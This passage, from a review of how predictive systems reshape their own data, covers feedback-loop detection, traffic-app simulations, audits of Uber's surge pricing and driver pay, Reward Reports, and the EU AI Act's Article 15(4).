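where p is each category's share. Ten equally busy streets give a value of 10. If one street carries 91% of the traffic and the other nine carry 1% each, the value is 1.2, although all ten are still in use. Pagan and colleagues simulated a content platform that people left when they received no recommendation, and where new users tended to come from the larger group. One group shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89, which reduces the effective number of groups from 2.0 to 1.2. Less variety can be a false alarm, as in the Florence simulations, where the apps moved traffic to a road with spare capacity. The measure also cannot detect people who were never in the records.

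Overrides and complaints can reveal discomfort that doesn't show up in load data, but the operator also has to count people who leave. Suppose 200 of 1,000 households override a thermostat event. Before the next event, 300 households leave the programme, including 150 of those 200, and the other 50 override again. The override rate falls from 20% to 7% (50 of the remaining 700), even though 35% of the original households have either left or overridden the second event. Overrides can also rise without any increase in discomfort if people have just learned from a news report how to override. Bystanders rarely appear in override or complaint counts, because they have nothing to override and may not know which company to complain to.

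### Forecasts that look accurate

A forecast that confirms itself may not trigger any of these signals. In another simulation by Pagan and colleagues, recommending an item raised the chance of a click by 20%, and leaving it out lowered the chance by 20%. The retrained model learned to predict the clicks, so a platform that measured only clicks would find it accurate. But its estimates of people's real interest, on a scale from 0 to 1, ended up about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other.

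Accuracy can also improve because badly served people give up. Suppose a clinic's automated phone line correctly recognises the speech of 95% of its 900 native speakers and 60% of its 100 other callers, or 91.5% overall. If half of the other callers stop phoning, the overall figure rises to 93.2%. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes monitoring by subgroup, which would show that the remaining 50 callers are still badly served, but not that 50 others have gone. The review also covers hold-out sets, which are groups of people whom the operator deliberately keeps outside the model's influence. According to the review, this raises ethical problems in medicine, where exclusion may mean missing a useful treatment.

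Software that detects changes in data has similar blind spots. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) simulated self-fulfilling loops in which certain predictions made similar cases more common. A standard detector that checks for rising errors failed in every scenario, because such loops do not always raise the error rate and can lower it. A second detector, which checks for changes in the data themselves, found all but the weakest loops when the model was causing them, but it cannot distinguish them from changes with an outside cause, such as a new road.

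The researchers' method, CheckerBoard, makes that distinction by experiment. For some or all cases, it replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern, such as "yes" for every case in one range and "no" for the rest. It then regularly swaps the "yes" and "no" answers. If the mix of cases keeps shifting in response to the swaps, the predictions are causing the change.

CheckerBoard detected most loops of moderate strength, but it raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs without a loop, far more than the roughly 1% implied by its significance level. It also failed on credit card data in which only 0.17% of cases were fraudulent. Gower-Winter and colleagues had no real data with a known loop to test it on. To use the method, operators must also make some wrong predictions on purpose. A charging company might accept this for a few cars, but a hospital might not.

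CheckerBoard became less likely to detect a loop when it split the cases with a model that caused its own loop, because the model soon reached a stable point and the data stopped changing. An operator therefore has to start looking for loops soon after launch. To help decide which systems deserve that effort, *When Predictions Shape Reality* suggests rating each one low, medium or high on how strongly its predictions change the data and on how serious the consequences are.

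### Simulation before deployment

With a simulation, an operator can test levels of use that have not yet occurred. The usual steps are:

1. Model the shared infrastructure, including its capacity and delays.
2. Generate trips or other demand from real records.
3. Give the simulated people rules for responding to the system.
4. Run the model without the system, then with a growing share of people following it.
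5. Compare the runs, including the results for bystanders.

Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome for *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024). They loaded public street maps and a random sample of trips, based on GPS records, into SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator that moves each car through the streets and models queues at traffic lights.

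The researchers acknowledge that drivers with and without an app affect each other on the simulated roads, so comparing the two groups within a run has the same flaw as an A/B test. Comparing a run of the whole city at 60% adoption with one at 0% avoids this problem, since cars in one run cannot delay cars in another, but the result depends on the model's accuracy.

Calibration means adjusting a model until its results match measurements, such as traffic counts and trip times. The operator should then check the model against data not used in the adjustment, perhaps from a week with roadworks. Even a close match is weak evidence about conditions that have never occurred. If no more than 100 cars have ever used the back road in one morning, the operator cannot tell from the records whether it jams at 300. If a third of drivers already use an app, the operator may have no recent data for calibrating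 the simulation in which nobody uses one.

People's responses are especially hard to calibrate. In the Italian simulations, the number of cars stayed the same at every adoption rate, and the software picked each car's departure time at random within one hour. The simulated drivers could not respond to a jam by taking the train, leaving earlier the next day or giving up the app.

A simulation that leaves out adaptation can make a system look worse than it is. On the two roads, simulated drivers who always obey the app would sit in an 80-minute jam every morning, while real drivers would soon return to the main road. Leaving out adaptation can also make a system look better than it is, because a simulation with a fixed number of cars omits induced demand.

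An operator who doesn't know how strongly people will respond can run the simulation with a range of values. In the car park example, suppose surveys suggest that every ten cars added to the forecast keep between 8 and 12 drivers away. Forecast errors shrink by a fifth each day if the number is 8, and grow by a fifth if it is 12. The operator therefore can't tell from the surveys whether the forecasts will settle, and a single run would hide this.

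### An outside audit of Uber's surge prices

In *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber*, Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2015) studied surge pricing without the ride-hailing company's help. Surge pricing multiplied normal fares when demand was high. They wrote a program that imitated the passenger app, ran it from 43 accounts spread over downtown San Francisco and midtown Manhattan, and collected four weeks of data. Every five seconds, each account reported a location and received the surge multiplier, the estimated wait and the positions of the eight nearest cars of each type.

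The researchers measured supply by counting the cars on the map and estimated demand by counting the cars that disappeared from it. A car could disappear because its driver had accepted a passenger or stopped work, so the count is an upper limit on completed pickups. It also leaves out people who wanted a ride but could not get one. The researchers also checked that their own accounts were not raising prices. When they placed all 43 accounts together in places where they expected no surge, such as residential areas at 4 a.m., the multiplier stayed at 1 for the whole hour.

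They found that Uber divided each city into areas with separate surge prices, which it updated every five minutes. The prices closely followed supply, demand and waiting times in the previous five minutes. Most surges lasted less than five minutes, so a driver who set off towards one would often arrive too late. Uber had presented surge pricing as a way to attract drivers as well as to reduce demand, but in the data, higher prices increased the number of cars only slightly and reduced demand substantially.

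The audit also found that, from April 2015, passengers in the same area at the same moment could receive different surge prices. Uber's engineers confirmed that a bug was responsible. The researchers could learn little about individual drivers, because Uber gave each car a new identifier whenever it came online and required drivers to sign an agreement not to collect data from their version of the app. The researchers declined to sign it.

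### Drivers' pay and waiting time

A later audit, *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), used records shared by 258 Uber drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The non-profit Worker Info Exchange had requested the records on the drivers' behalf under British data protection law, which lets people demand a copy of the data that a company holds about them.

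In early 2023 Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London. It had previously kept a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25%, but now began calculating the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Binns and colleagues compared the year before the change with the year after, adjusting for inflation. Average hourly pay fell from £22.20 to £19.06 including time spent waiting for a job, but only from £37.01 to £35.91 excluding it.

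These figures imply that drivers were on a job for about 60% of their time on the app before the change and 53% after it, so most of the loss came from longer waits. Uber does not pay for waiting time, so if its target counted only what it pays drivers, the extra waiting would be a side effect.

Some of the other changes did not show up in averages. Uber's mean share of the fare stayed at 25%, which supports the company's claim that its share was stable. But the median rose to 29%, and on some trips Uber took more than half. Its share was largest on the most expensive fares. Of 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

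The researchers also tested whether past experience still helped to predict pay. They trained a model on one year's trips and tested it on another's, where a score of 1 meant perfect predictions and 0 meant predictions no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023, while one trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on 2024. They conclude that drivers' old knowledge became much less useful, though drivers may be able to rebuild it. The scores are too uneven to confirm this, because a model trained on 2019 still scored 0.83 on 2024. Uber also appears to have changed what a fare field in its records meant in 2022, which could have contributed to the extreme result for 2023.

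The 258 drivers were volunteers from a workforce of about 100,000, and may have been unhappier with Uber than most. Binns and colleagues do not claim that dynamic pricing caused the changes in pay and waiting. Some drivers told them that Uber had recently recruited thousands of new drivers, which would also have made waits longer.

### Reward Reports

Auditors can judge a system more easily if its operator has written down what it was meant to achieve. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposes that designers document what a system optimises and what they assume, and revise the document as the system changes. Model cards, an older format, describe a trained model at one point in time. A Reward Report would also explain why the designers chose the learning method, what they expected from it, and what evidence would show that they were wrong.

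In a report on the app for the two roads, the designers might state that its target is the forecast number of minutes saved and that they expect no more than 5% of drivers to follow its advice. They could also commit to reviewing the target if trips take more than three minutes longer than forecast. If adoption passed 5%, an auditor could ask how the operator had responded.

Gilbert and colleagues support the idea with argument and sample reports, including one for a traffic control project, but give no evidence that such reports prevent harm. The operator writes the report and could leave out an assumption it would prefer not to discuss.

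### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Gilbert and colleagues complained that proposed rules for AI often assumed that systems stay the same after release. The European Union's AI Act, which was still a draft when they wrote, does cover high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Article 15(4) requires their providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, and to take suitable measures against any such feedback loops.

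This duty does not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

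The listed uses include safety components in road traffic management and electricity supply, and software that allocates work based on people's behaviour or personal traits. A traffic signal controller might therefore qualify, but an app that suggests routes or a home charger that follows prices probably would not. It is also debatable whether the wording covers a model that stays fixed between monthly retrainings. Because Article 15(4) concerns biased outputs, it may not cover a rebound peak or traffic that swings between two roads.

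### Records that outsiders cannot get

An outsider trying to trace a side effect to a system would ideally have each forecast, the action that followed, the number of people who received the same advice and the date of every change to the model. Companies rarely release such records. Cornacchia and colleagues could not include Waze and Apple Maps in their simulations because neither offered a public interface for requesting routes. Chen and colleagues could not publish their Uber data because of the company's terms of service, although they offered to share part of it with researchers at well-known institutions.

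Data obtained through a legal right can still be incomplete. Uber's files did not link payments to trips, so Binns and colleagues had to match them by time, and they could not calculate Uber's share of fares for the year before dynamic pricing. Uber has since begun to show drivers its average share for each week, but not its share for each trip. Public agencies such as Caltrans may face similar limits.

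Bystanders are in a weaker position, because a right to see one's own data does not help people the company has no data on. According to Cornacchia and colleagues, navigation apps sent so many drivers through the small town of Leonia, New Jersey, in 2017 that residents could not get out of their driveways. A resident who had never used the apps could have counted the cars, but a request for personal data would not have shown how many the apps had sent.
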